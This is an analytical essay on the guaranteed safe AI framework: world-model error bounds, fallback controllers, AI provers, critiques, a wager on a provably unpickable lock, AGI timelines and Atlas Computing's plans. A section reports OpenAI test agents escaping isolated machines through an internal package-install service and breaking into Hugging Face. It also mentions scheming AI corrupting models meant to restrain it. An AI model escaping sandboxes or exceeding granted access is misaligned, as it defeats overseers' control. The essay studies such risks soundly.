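A footnote in the paper gives a simple formula for how an imperfect world model weakens a guarantee over time. Suppose that a system is safe whenever its model is right, and that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε, whatever happened before. The model is then right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, at the first two with probability at least (1 − ε)², and so on. Over *n* steps, the probability that the system stays safe is at least

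(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step (ε = 0.001), the guarantee over 1,000 steps is about 37%. With an error rate of one in a million (ε = 0.000001), it is 99.9%. Keeping the total risk at 1% requires an error rate per step of about 0.01 divided by the number of steps.

The tank's controller checks the level every 5 seconds, or 17,280 times a day. If the error rate is one in a million per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is at least 98.3% over a day but only 0.2% over a year. These are lower bounds, and the real tank may well do better, since a wrong model doesn't always cause an overflow.

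Someone has to estimate ε from observation or from physics, because ε describes the gap between the model and reality, and the verifier works only with the model. To be 95% confident that errors are rarer than one in a million, an engineer would have to watch about 3 million steps without seeing one, which for the tank takes nearly six months. The estimate then holds only while conditions stay the same. An attacker who can steer the system into unusual situations will look for those where the model is wrong, which makes the past error rate a poor guide to the next step.

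Ammann suggests several ways to cope with this. Operators can deploy a system for a fixed period and shut it down unless the verifier approves it again. They can also run a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches the system to a more cautious mode when they diverge. Short periods help only if something improves between them, because ten periods of 100 steps with the same flawed model carry the same total risk as 1,000 steps in a row. A monitor that caught an upstream pump doubling the tank's inflow would give the engineer a chance to correct the model.

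Another of Ammann's suggestions pairs an advanced controller that isn't fully trusted with a simple one that is. The verifier has to show only that the simple controller could still rescue the system if it took over shortly. In the tank example, the simple controller shuts the valve. At 88 litres, another five seconds of inflow would bring the level to 98 at most, so the advanced controller may continue. At 92 litres, the level could reach 102, so the simple controller takes over immediately. Each proof covers only a few seconds, so it doesn't require predicting the advanced controller's behaviour further ahead.

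### Training an expert prover with weaker AI

The upper end of the verifier scale requires AI that can prove things about real systems as well as an expert. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a way to train one using only AI that is itself below human level:

1. Index the existing literature.
2. Translate it into formal statements and proofs.
3. Train the translator and the prover together, so that each improves the other.

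The translator gives the prover a growing supply of theorems to train on. The prover's results also help improve the translator, since a false translation of a true theorem has no proof. Because a proof checker checks its proofs, the prover can train on millions of problems without human help.

This training improves proofs more reliably than it improves translations. For example, the careless translation of the tank's requirement leaves out the time between checks, but it is also true and easy to prove, so a loop that rewards provable statements would keep it.

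*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that this plan might be realised "in the coming years", which is the closest it comes to dating any ability in the framework. Work on the plan could at least start in 2024, because it needed no AI above human level. Progress since then has supported the paper's optimism. Ammann reports that the share of problems solved on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, rose from 26% to 63% in about a year as developers trained language models on feedback from proof assistants. Verifying code is closer to what the framework needs, and Tegmark said in a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, that AI could prove that a given piece of code met its specification in 96% of cases, up from 68% a year earlier.

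Because a better prover doesn't produce a world model, Ammann also proposes an AI assistant that would work with human modellers much as coding assistants work with programmers. It would draft parts of a model, suggest changes, and look for consequences likely to surprise the modeller. For example, if an engineer forgot to limit the tank's inflow, the assistant might show a case in which the tank fills in one second. As early evidence, Ammann cites WorldCoder, an AI system that writes its model of an environment as a program.

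Ammann does not want to fully automate this work, because a mistaken or scheming AI could build its errors into the model that is supposed to restrain it, so human experts have to be able to audit the result. This precaution is sensible, but it limits how much AI can speed up the plan. If an assistant drafts a model of an electricity grid in an afternoon and the experts need a year to read it, a better assistant saves very little time.

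### Whether good models arrive before dangerous AI

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts that anyone can model the world accurately enough. They argue that an AI must be able to predict the results of its actions to carry out a dangerous plan. If such an AI is possible, then accurate world models are possible too, and if accurate models are impossible, the AI is less likely to succeed.

The argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI will soon be able to take over the world but that the world is too complicated to model. But causing harm takes less accuracy than guaranteeing safety. By the formula above, an AI whose model is wrong once in a thousand steps would have about a 90% chance of completing a 100-step plan and a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-step plan. An attack with a 37% chance of success is alarming, but a 37% chance of staying safe is far too low for a guarantee.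 An attacker can also correct mistakes along the way and may need to succeed only once.

The AI's model may also be useless to anyone else, because it may exist only as numbers in a neural network, and the framework needs a model that people can read and a verifier can reason about. If the only way to get such a model is to extract it from an AI that is already dangerous, the framework has the same problem as Tegmark and Omohundro's second step, because its tools would become available only once the danger existed.

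The forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was largely about this point. A sceptic argued that the world model would have to be nearly as intelligent as the AI it checks. For example, the AI might write a program that exploits a *zero-day*, a security flaw unknown to the software's maintainers. A world model that cannot distinguish this program from a harmless one must either allow both or block both. Making the model more cautious wouldn't help, because it would then block all code.

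A defender replied that the model only has to predict what the specification covers. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the Earth's climate, and cryptographers can prove things about a protocol without modelling the people who use it. A rule such as "the AI never copies itself to an external computer" might need only a modest model. The defender also expected the modelling to become substantially easier with help from AI at ASL-2 and ASL-3, the second and third levels of Anthropic's scale for rating how dangerous systems could be.

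The sceptic accepted the examples but pointed out that engineers can already check bridges and protocols. To be worth building, the framework has to make new things checkable without a model as clever as the AI. The defender's best candidate was a detailed model of the human body, which could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow even if the AI that designed the chemical has extensive knowledge of other subjects. Such a model would cover one subject in depth, unlike a language model such as GPT-3, which has shallow knowledge of many. Nobody had built one, so the example shows what might be possible but not when it could be done.

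How soon the tools arrive therefore depends on what is being modelled. For a tank, a railway or a well-documented protocol, people can write the model with help from AI that is not yet dangerous. A model that must recognise any harmful program, or any attempt to manipulate a person, may have to be about as capable as the AI it restrains, and for such models the sceptic's objection is still unanswered.

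Ammann limits the framework to subjects that science understands well and that chaotic effects don't dominate, which avoids some of the hardest cases. The framework does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Its target is roughly ASL-4 AI, which may be too dangerous for people to deal with directly but cannot yet discover and exploit new physical principles just by thinking. One commenter saw a tension between Ammann giving the ability to manipulate people as one reason for keeping such an AI behind a verifier and the fact that nobody has explained how to write a sound model of human psychology. The framework can keep the AI away from conversation, but it would then lose whatever useful work depends on conversation.

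### What the applications wait for

The applications in the paper range from translating code to stabilising the climate. The table below orders these two and others that supporters of the framework have proposed, starting with those for which AI is the main thing missing.

| Application | What it waits for |
|---|---|
| Translating code into another language | AI that writes the new code and proves that it behaves like the old |
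| Securing critical software | The same, plus AI that infers specifications from old code and its tests |
| Trains, aircraft and self-driving cars | Wider models of the surroundings, since some narrow uses already exist |
| Electricity grids and supply chains | Reliable models, and operators willing to rely on them |
| Checking drugs for harm | A detailed computer model of the human body |
| Screening DNA synthesis | Models of how viruses enter cells, and controls built into the machines |
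| Stabilising the climate | Models of the climate and of human responses, and agreement among governments |

Code translation comes first because the new program has to do the same thing as the old one, so the old program supplies most of the specification. Translation also needs hardly any world model beyond the rules of the two programming languages. A better prover therefore speeds up most of the job.

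To secure software, AI also has to work out what the old code was supposed to do, which may not be clear from the code alone. Ammann thinks securing software could justify the effort by itself. An AI that only finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, whereas a proof that a program has no bugs of a certain kind helps only defenders. Even if this work succeeded, attackers could still exploit flaws that the specification or the hardware model missed, though they would have fewer to exploit.

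For electricity grids and the applications after them, a prover could be ready years before anyone has a model to use it on. Engineers have to measure the grid's equipment, and someone has to persuade the operator that the certificate covers the real grid. Ammann's proposal for DNA synthesis would check each viral protein against the proteins on the surface of human cells. Biologists and computer scientists disagree about how hard that is. Climate stabilisation fits Ammann's criteria worst. The weather is chaotic, the outcome depends on what billions of people do, and even a flawless certificate would not settle how governments should share the costs.

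### A portfolio without a calendar

The framework gives no years for the levels on its scales or for its applications. The prover may come "in the coming years", and Ammann expects modelling assistants "soon". The deadline has no fixed date either, because the framework has to be ready by the time AI reaches roughly ASL-4.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes an "anytime" portfolio of research instead of giving dates. The term comes from computer science, where an anytime algorithm gives a usable answer whenever someone stops it and a better one if it runs for longer. For research, this means funding several lines of work at once, so that the best available safety methods are as good as possible whenever dangerous AI arrives. For example, a verified microkernel is useful even if nobody ever models a power grid.

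This is an advantage over the Tegmark–Omohundro plan, which protects people fully only once every powerful chip checks proofs. But it also makes it hard to show that the framework has failed, because almost any result can count as progress under a plan with useful by-products and no dates. A funder would still need to know how much safety to expect by a given year. The by-products also may not achieve the main goal. Better software security would make it harder for an AI to escape or for a thief to steal it, but would not by itself be enough to determine whether the AI's plan for the grid was safe.

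Another benefit that could come early, according to Ammann, is that rival companies or governments could check a certificate without trusting each other. A certificate might show, for example, that a computing cluster had stayed below an agreed limit on training. With suitable cryptography, it could do so without revealing what the cluster was training. The rivals would still need to agree on the limit and have hardware that accurately reports its own use.

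### Why Zac Hatfield-Dodds declined to sign

The programmer Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the paper was drafted and declined an offer to be a coauthor. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool used by about a million developers that automatically searches for inputs that make a program break its own rules. In the discussion of the July 2024 essay *Provably Safe AI*, he wrote that he strongly supported the research as part of a diverse portfolio, but he considered the paper "uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification and overly dismissive of other approaches".

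His main reason was that he did not believe any of the proposed approaches would guarantee safety. He considered safety a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology, and he thought both the world model and the specification had problems that would be fatal in practice. He suggested trying to write them for a biology laboratory so that they block dangerous results without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on biosecurity. An experiment that helps prevent a pandemic may look much like one that helps start one, and the difference may lie in who does it and how they use the results.

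Hatfield-Dodds (2024) made the same complaint about the framework's structure in an October talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argued that splitting safety into a model, a specification and a verifier moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking directly whether it would. The framework's supporters can fairly answer that a written model lets others find mistakes in its assumptions. That makes the problem easier to work on, but it doesn't provide evidence that the model matches reality.

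One of the authors replied to Hatfield-Dodds's comments on the essay by quoting the paper, which says that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees and suggests that interpretability tools might instead extract readable decision rules from a trained network. This answers only part of his objection, because the passage allows for another way to get a guarantee, while he wanted to combine proof with experiments and tests that give none. The paper's abstract also says it will argue that the main alternatives are inadequate, which is hard to reconcile with treating them as equal parts of a portfolio.

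Later defences of the framework were closer to his position. A supporter in the same discussion described it as "largely a swiss cheesey worldview", meaning that imperfect layers of protection are stacked so that their holes don't line up. Ammann wrote that the framework was not a cure-all and belonged in a portfolio with other methods. Another commenter said that "guaranteed" is then the wrong word, since people expect a layer of Swiss cheese to have holes.

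Hatfield-Dodds responded to Ammann that advocates describe closed, well-understood systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, but near-future AI in general when asked why it matters. He called the framework "vaporware", a product that people announce but never deliver, and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old, ARIA and others were funding projects to test the idea, and several researchers were deliberately waiting for better AI tools. By then Hatfield-Dodds had already staked $10,000 against a small physical test of the idea, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it.

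## Dated forecasts and a wager, July 2024 to December 2026

Hatfield-Dodds made his bet in the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, a short document based on a conversation between Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber in July 2024. Goldhaber was a coauthor of the guaranteed safe AI framework and then directed FAR.Labs, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers. The year before, Tegmark and Omohundro had said only that their approach would "soon" be feasible, but Goldhaber and Omohundro gave dates or numbers of years.

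| Forecast | Due | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI proves theorems as well as a person with a PhD | About July 2026 | "Many researchers" in the field |
| AI writes verified control software in an afternoon | About July 2026 | Goldhaber and Omohundro, who write that it "may" happen |
| A version of Llama 4 starts to replace insecure code | 2025 | Goldhaber and Omohundro, as a "potential positive scenario" |
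| An AI "warning shot" (29% chance) | 20 October 2026 | The prediction market Manifold |
| Human-level AI | 2027 | Leopold Aschenbrenner |
| Superhuman AI | 2028 or 2029 | Leopold Aschenbrenner |

Most of these estimates come from other people, and Goldhaber and Omohundro's own two describe what could happen rather than what they expect.

### Llama 4 and the world's insecure code

By late 2026, AI had passed the theorem-proving mark and begun to write verified code for real projects. The Llama 4 scenario did not come true.

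When Goldhaber and Omohundro were writing, Meta had just released Llama 3.1, an AI model that anyone could download and train further and that performed about as well as the best closed models. They expected public access to powerful models to keep growing. In their scenario, supporters of provable safety would adapt the next Llama in 2025 to write verified software and hardware designs. Organisations would give it their existing code and documentation and get back faster, provably secure replacements, and the world's software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear". The same AI would then redesign chips, cryptography and social institutions. Governments would sign treaties that hardware enforces, and GPUs would run only AI models with proven limits.

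Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, but the rest of the forecast did not come true. Software vulnerabilities did not disappear. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents the company was testing in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, partly through zero-days in the platform's software.

The missed date is not much evidence about what AI can do, since later models are much stronger than Llama 4. The scenario's weak assumption is that replacements spread as fast as AI can write them. Even with a perfect code generator, someone at each organisation has to work out what the old code was for, install the new version and deal with whatever stops working.

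### Preparing now and building later

Based on their forecasts, Goldhaber and Omohundro advised people to prepare for powerful future tools rather than put large efforts into building systems with the tools of 2024. In their example, a software team spends a year designing, building and testing a system that uses AI to control an industrial process safely. Two years later, an AI tool might produce a formally verified version in an afternoon, provided someone gives it a specification.

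A team that started building this system in July 2024 would finish in July 2025, while a team that waited for the tool would finish in July 2026. The second team would save a year of work and have a proof. The advice to wait makes more sense for big jobs. If replacing an industry's software would take ten years with current tools, waiting two years for a tool that does the job quickly would save nearly eight years.

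Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed 14 kinds of preparatory project. One is a searchable database of specifications, so that engineers don't have to write each one from scratch. Another is translation between formal languages, because a programmer who verifies code in Dafny has almost no way to use the large library of theorems that mathematicians have proved in Lean. They also wanted formal models of mechanical engineering and other disciplines, whose practices nobody had written down in a form a prover could use. A few projects involve building things, such as small demonstration networks that others could copy after an attack. One example is a provably secure camera system.

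The advice has two risks. If the tool is late, a team that waited for it has nothing to use in the meantime. People who write specifications without building anything may also not discover what they left out. For example, the careless water tank specification covered only the moments when the controller checks the level, a gap that is easy to miss until someone runs a tank.

Waiting also leaves less time before the deadline. If the tools arrived in July 2026 and human-level AI arrived at the end of 2027, people would have 18 months to install everything the tools produced. ARIA made a similar judgement when it changed its plan in 2025, but it funded tools immediately.

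### The warning shot

Goldhaber and Omohundro expected little demand for proven infrastructure until an AI had caused serious harm. They thought an AI-powered attack on the power grid, the financial system or communications would change this very quickly, and that whoever had a plan ready would then have a lot of influence. They cited the 29% on Manifold, where people bet with play money, as a reason to have detailed plans within two years.

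Manifold's question, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, was narrower. It required a single event to make at least two of six named organisations sharply increase their work on AI alignment. The six were OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Meta's AI research group, Microsoft and BAAI, a Chinese research institute. The event did not have to harm anyone, so an alarming laboratory result could count. A disaster that led governments to rebuild the power grid would not count unless at least two of the organisations also responded in this way. Manifold's estimate had fallen to 16% by April 2025 and was 18% that December.

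The Hugging Face incident came seven months later. OpenAI's agents were taking a very difficult hacking test on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of them searched online for the answers and in the process took over parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face counted "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026).

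On 26 August OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and announced stricter alignment requirements. It had already delayed some of its most advanced training. This seems to meet the market's requirement for one organisation, but the market could resolve yes only if a second organisation on its list changed course over the same event. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped from internal tests, but Anthropic is not on the list, and the rules exclude the combined effect of several smaller events.

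The changes people asked for after the incident matter more for provable safety. OpenAI prioritized better-isolated test computers, less internet access, tighter control over its models' weights and more monitoring of their written reasoning. These are conventional security measures, and none depends on a proof. But the incident was far milder than the attack Goldhaber and Omohundro imagined, so it is a weak test of their prediction about demand.

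The agents escaped through an internal service for installing software packages. The test computers had no internet access of their own, but they could reach this service, which could go online, and the agents made it send requests for them. Even if OpenAI had proved that no test computer was connected directly to the internet, the proof would have missed this route and the agents would still have got out.

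### A lock that nobody can pick

One of the 14 projects was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In an ordinary lock, the parts that sense the shape of the key also check whether the shape is right. A lockpicker exploits this by feeling how the lock responds and working towards the correct shape. Many front doors can also be opened with a "bump key", a key with every notch filed down, which a burglar inserts and taps with a mallet. Omohundro's preferred design would separate the sensing from the checking, so that nothing an attacker can reach reveals anything about the correct key.

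Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". The project needs a world model of how metal parts move and what tools a picker may use, a specification that the lock stays shut without its key, and a proof connecting them. Anyone can then test the result by trying to pick the lock. He offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would attempt the project or that it would fail. He also offered to bet against anyone building a library of machine-learning methods with useful proven limits on their behaviour.

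Omohundro declined to bet. He explained that he was not saying these projects would happen, only that they should, and that he saw no huge barriers to them. But a coauthor of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted the bet on the lock, and they agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, the proof covers mechanical picking, and someone has made at least three locks to that design.
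- If the lock passes that test, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it, for example in an open challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON. Hatfield-Dodds wins if one of them succeeds, and the coauthor wins if credible attempts have all failed.
- If it is unclear whether anyone really produced the locks, or no credible expert tries to pick one, each side gives half its stake to a charity that both accept.
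- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys that the proof covers, and the pickers must be able to study it beforehand.
- Raemon, from the team that runs the forum LessWrong, settles disputes, and expects in practice to go with the team's majority vote.

The coauthor at first questioned the need for three locks, saying that even one prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds answered that a lock people can make only once is not usable in practice, and that somebody might bend a part a few hours into a picking contest. The coauthor agreed. Other commenters asked what counts as picking, for instance whether using a motorised key with pressure sensors does, and one suggested letting the arbiter decide whether the definition was adequate.

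The coauthor staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Leaving aside the charity outcome, the coauthor gains on average only if the chance of winning is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The coauthor later reported that this chance had fallen "below 10%", making the bet roughly break-even at best. The coauthor had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical devices to start within six months, but none had. The coauthor still did not concede, being unsure how much progress better AI alone might bring.

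The bet is still open because its first test falls at the end of December 2026. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody made the locks, that will show that two years of rapid progress in AI provers were not enough to get one built, but not that such a lock is impossible. The coauthor's update suggests that no lock was built partly because nobody started.

### A "5-10-year Manhattan project"

Another commenter wrote that the whole programme would need at least a "5-10-year Manhattan project", even with powerful AI to help. The commenter therefore expected that most of it would not be ready by Aschenbrenner's dates, even with a great deal of money.

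Omohundro replied that if AI progressed as fast as Aschenbrenner predicted, AIs would do most of the work. People would have to work out what they wanted the AIs to accomplish, but they could do that before AI became dangerous. The critic accepted the point about automation but did not think it addressed the main bottleneck. Programmers would have to change how they work, and somebody would have to upgrade large parts of existing infrastructure, much of it physical.

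Omohundro agreed that the human response was "the great unknown". He thought programmers would not need to learn formal verification, because they could tell an AI to do it once they realised that it mattered. He suspected that it would take AI-caused disasters for them to realise this. He pointed to how quickly technology companies were building data centres as a sign that people can move fast.

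The critic's argument is stronger. The estimate of five to ten years already assumed powerful AI, so Omohundro's reply works only if AI speeds things up much more than the critic had allowed for. Even then, the work that AI cannot speed up would limit how soon the project could finish. If AI instantly did nine tenths of a ten-year project, the rest would still take a year, and if it did half, the rest would take five. A project started in July 2026, when the tools were forecast to be ready, would therefore finish in mid-2027 or mid-2031, respectively.

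Some of Omohundro's own examples also suggest that fixing insecure machines takes time. In August 2024 he cited a news report that hackers had found flaws in US voting machines too late for them to be fixed. He also cited a flaw in AMD processors going back to 2006, which could let an attacker infect a computer so deeply that its owner might have to throw it away. AI could design a better processor and prove things about it, but a factory would still have to make it and millions of people would have to replace their computers. The speed at which data centres are built is a poor guide to how quickly this would happen, because the companies building them expect to make money, while the owner of a working voting machine or door lock has much less reason to hurry.

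### How far away the deadline is

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he extended trends in computing power, spending, algorithms and energy, and concluded that AI would be able to do any remote job by about 2027. He expected such AI to speed up AI research and lead to vastly superhuman systems about a year later. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

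Omohundro found the dates technologically plausible but thought social upheaval could change them drastically. In a major war, for example, chip factories and data centres would be likely targets, and losing them could slow AI a great deal. He and Goldhaber argued that people should begin preparing at once if there was more than a 10% chance that, by 2030, AI would transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, so their case for starting early does not depend on 2027 being right.

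Two forecasts from November 2026 differ widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

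| Forecaster | Made in | Nearer milestone | Further milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 2023 | "Weak AGI", 2027 | "AGI with robots", 2032 |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Human-level AI, 2027 | Superhuman AI, 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus | 2026 | "Weak AGI", September 2027 | "AGI with robots", November 2030 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Equal to the best AI researchers, about 2028 | Equal to the best experts in every field, by 2030 |
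| Erdil | November 2026 | Better than any expert, 20% chance before 2029 | Full automation, 2040 |

The milestones differ, so a gap of a year or two between rows means little. The earlier Metaculus date was about four years away when Tegmark and Omohundro published their paper. In December 2026 it is nine months away, and the later one is a little under four years away. A five-year project that began now would finish at the end of 2031, and a ten-year one at the end of 2036. Both would finish after Patel's forecast date and before Erdil's median.

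Patel moved the date forward mainly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics, much the same ability that the roadmaps depended on AI gaining.

A pause in AI development was one way to try to extend the deadline, but Goldhaber and Omohundro considered it unstable because other countries would carry on. Omohundro had signed a public letter calling for a pause, but he didn't think the letter had slowed anything down, and he expected a pause to extend the deadline only briefly at best. A commenter objected that even a temporary pause could be useful, and that a pause in just one country would still leave fewer people working on dangerous AI.

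In 2024 a pause would also have held back the provers that the roadmaps needed. By late 2026 those provers were good enough that a pause would delay the roadmaps less, and it would give people more time to agree on specifications and replace hardware.

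## Atlas Computing and other nonprofit plans, 2023 to 2026

The American nonprofit Atlas Computing began preparing for better AI tools nine months before Goldhaber and Omohundro advised people to do so. Evan Miyazono, a physicist who had led research at the technology company Protocol Labs, founded it in October 2023. It soon raised nearly $1 million, mostly from Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder. According to its launch announcement, it had two staff and no office. Miyazono had worked closely at Protocol Labs with David Dalrymple, who went on to direct ARIA's programme, but Atlas took no money from ARIA.

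### A person specifies, an AI answers, a program checks

In Atlas's architecture, a person writes a specification that lists at least the basic safety requirements. An AI system returns possible solutions, each with evidence that it meets the specification. A conventional program with no machine learning then checks the evidence. For the water tank, the AI would return controller code and a proof that the tank cannot overflow.

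Atlas also wants to give people conventional tools for examining a specification before they rely on it. One tool might search for behaviour that the specification allows but the engineer doesn't expect, such as a controller that never opens the valve.

Atlas compares its approach with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. Only a language model can apply principles that nuanced, so the model has to both follow them and judge whether it has complied. Atlas would add a minimum set of objective rules that a conventional program enforces.

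The architecture is Dalrymple's, but Atlas planned to use it differently. While ARIA funded basic research, Atlas wanted to build narrower tools that "should be possible" without any of ARIA's results. Atlas would find users and learn what they needed, which would make ARIA's results easier to adopt later. Even if Atlas only partly succeeded, its tools would help people review what AI produces.

Atlas was right that it could start without ARIA. Its first prototype, chosen in October 2024, used Aeneas, an existing framework that translates Rust code into languages such as Lean. It is too early to tell whether Atlas has made ARIA's results easier to adopt, because ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027.

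### Software and poisons

Atlas began with two projects. One was to use AI to make formal verification cheap enough for ordinary software. In its brief on the subject, Atlas Computing lists four kinds of tool that this requires:

- tools that write specifications from ordinary language;
- tools that help people understand and compare specifications and find edge cases in them;
- tools that write a program from a specification with little or no human help;
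- tools that prove, or give other evidence, that the program meets the specification.

Conventional software could already do part of the second job, but the other three needed AI that was not yet reliable in early 2024. With all four, a programmer could also keep the specification and have AI rewrite the program whenever something the program depends on changes.

The other project was a contest to predict whether chemicals are toxic. Atlas modelled it on CASP, in which teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. Atlas wanted to show that people can write useful, objective specifications for physical systems as well as software. A specification for a drug might list biological effects and set a limit on each, such as how strongly the drug may interfere with a particular enzyme.

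This project needed AI that could accurately predict what an unfamiliar molecule does in the body, which a better theorem prover does not provide. Neural networks had overtaken older methods of predicting toxicity by 2015, but researchers later altered the standard test data, so it is unclear how much predictions have improved since.

The project also fits Atlas's architecture less well than software does. A conventional program can check a proof about code, but it can't work out from a molecule's formula whether the molecule will damage the liver. That evidence has to come from a laboratory or a trained predictor. A contest would show how often each predictor is wrong, which could support a statistical guarantee, but only for molecules similar to those in the contest.

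Miyazono (2024) wrote in *Atlas Computing updates* in February 2024 that the contest would remain a low priority "for another month or two". His updates from July 2024 to February 2026 do not mention it. Other groups have since run similar contests. OpenADMET's *Blind Challenges* describes one on the molecular features that cause toxicity and other problems in drugs, with entries due by 19 January 2026. The organisers want better predictions for drug discovery, so their contest does not replace the specification language that Atlas had in mind.

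### What Atlas planned for 2024

Atlas's forecast that AI could bring verification into wide use "in years not decades" dates from early 2024, so nobody could call it wrong until well into the 2030s. Its plans for its own work were easier to check. In February 2024, Miyazono listed four top goals for the year:

| Goal for 2024 | What Miyazono later reported |
|---|---|
| Hold a 200-person conference on AI with provable safety properties | A summit of about 40 experts in March 2025 and a larger project, the FMxAI conference, in autumn 2025 |
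| Persuade at least one government official to help train more researchers in AI and formal verification | No success reported |
| Persuade NIST, the US standards agency, that provable safety properties are an important approach | No success reported, though a colleague planned to attend a NIST event in July 2024 |
| Fund the toxicity contest and recruit someone to lead it | No further mention |

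None of these goals depended on better AI. Judging by Miyazono's updates, Atlas met none of them in 2024, although he revised the list in July. The conference goal came closest to being met. Miyazono reported in November 2025 that 70% of survey respondents would attend another and highly recommend it to colleagues, but he did not say how many people attended.

Atlas also wrote a milestones document for experts and policy advisers. It listed signs of progress that would "unlock more interest" in using AI for formal verification. The list resembles a conditional schedule, in which each result gives funders and officials a reason to take the next step.

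Atlas's main product of 2024 was a roadmap of AI tools that would make formal verification specialists far more productive. Atlas wrote it with Shaowei Lin of the Topos Institute, a research nonprofit, and Miyazono announced it in July. In the abstract for *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis*, a talk about the roadmap, Lin called formal verification "our best bet" for protecting society's systems from attack. Lin favoured building programs that are correct by construction over having a language model write them one token, or word fragment, at a time.

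Atlas and Topos planned to spend the rest of 2024 on prototypes. In October, Miyazono announced that the first would test whether software developers could easily write and debug formal specifications with help from AI. Atlas, which was then a year old and had four people, had not yet built this prototype.

The officials and researchers Miyazono spoke to at Amazon's cloud business, the National Security Agency and elsewhere supported using AI for verification. He concluded that the main limit was a shortage of trained people. A year later, in the talk *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, Miyazono (2025) suggested that AI could "soon" make up for the shortage. The forum proposal *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes that philanthropists increase both the number of experts and the number of critical systems each can secure. Better AI mainly raises the second number, and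 the proposed fellowship would raise the first by training experts quickly.

### From building tools to starting organisations

In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave Atlas a grant for its tool to generate, review and validate formal specifications for computer code. The grant was one of 27 in a $10 million programme described in Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). Open Collective's *Atlas Computing*, a public record of Atlas's accounts, lists $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences.

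Miyazono explained in March 2025 that Atlas planned to start with plain-language descriptions of cryptography and hoped the same method would later work for other kinds of policy. Atlas hired the researcher Jason Gross for the ten months of the grant, but by April he had left to pursue more ambitious autoformalization projects. Lin and another researcher, Alexandre Rademaker, were joining part-time. Miyazono also announced a collaboration with the Beneficial AI Foundation, in which Atlas would help make sure that a specification was correct and the foundation would verify that the code met it.

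Meanwhile, in July 2024, Atlas brought in Mehmet Sencan for three months to prototype hardware devices that could control how people use AI chips. Miyazono compared the devices to an international nuclear inspector for every GPU. Early in 2025 Atlas turned this work into a separate company, Earendil, with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Miyazono stayed on as an adviser.

Atlas Computing made a bigger change in August 2025, when it announced a new strategy. It would list the most important neglected problems that powerful AI creates, along with possible solutions and the skills each one needs, and make it easier for specialists to start work on them. Miyazono had also become a research fellow at Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches *focused research organisations*, which are temporary nonprofits that each pursue one technical goal. He moved much of the verification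 and hardware work there because, he wrote, both efforts "make more sense at the scale" of such an organisation.

For its first focused research organisations, Convergent looked for projects that needed 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20–50 million and three to seven years (Marblestone, 2025, *Focused Research Organizations*). Even a project at the bottom of that range would cost nearly ten times the total Atlas had raised by spring 2026, which was about $2.07 million.

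*Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks*, on Atlas Computing's website, describes Miyazono as still designing an organisation to build tools that generate and validate specifications. If the organisation opened in January 2027 and lasted three to seven years, it would finish between the end of 2029 and the end of 2033. That is still "years not decades", but only a three-year run would finish before 2030, the year by which Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field. Some of the organisation's tools could be ready sooner.

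According to the website, experiments Gross ran before he left suggested that "today's AI is sufficient for meaningful progress" in using verification to defend software. Atlas had written in early 2024 that AI-assisted verification first needed to advance. It now considered AI good enough to begin and saw setting up an organisation as the next step.

In February 2026 Miyazono announced that Atlas was ready to build such organisations itself. He wrote that many grantmakers complain that too few organisations have the knowledge, skills, contacts and approach to solve the most important problems. Atlas would therefore start from a problem, design the solution most likely to work and then recruit people to carry it out.

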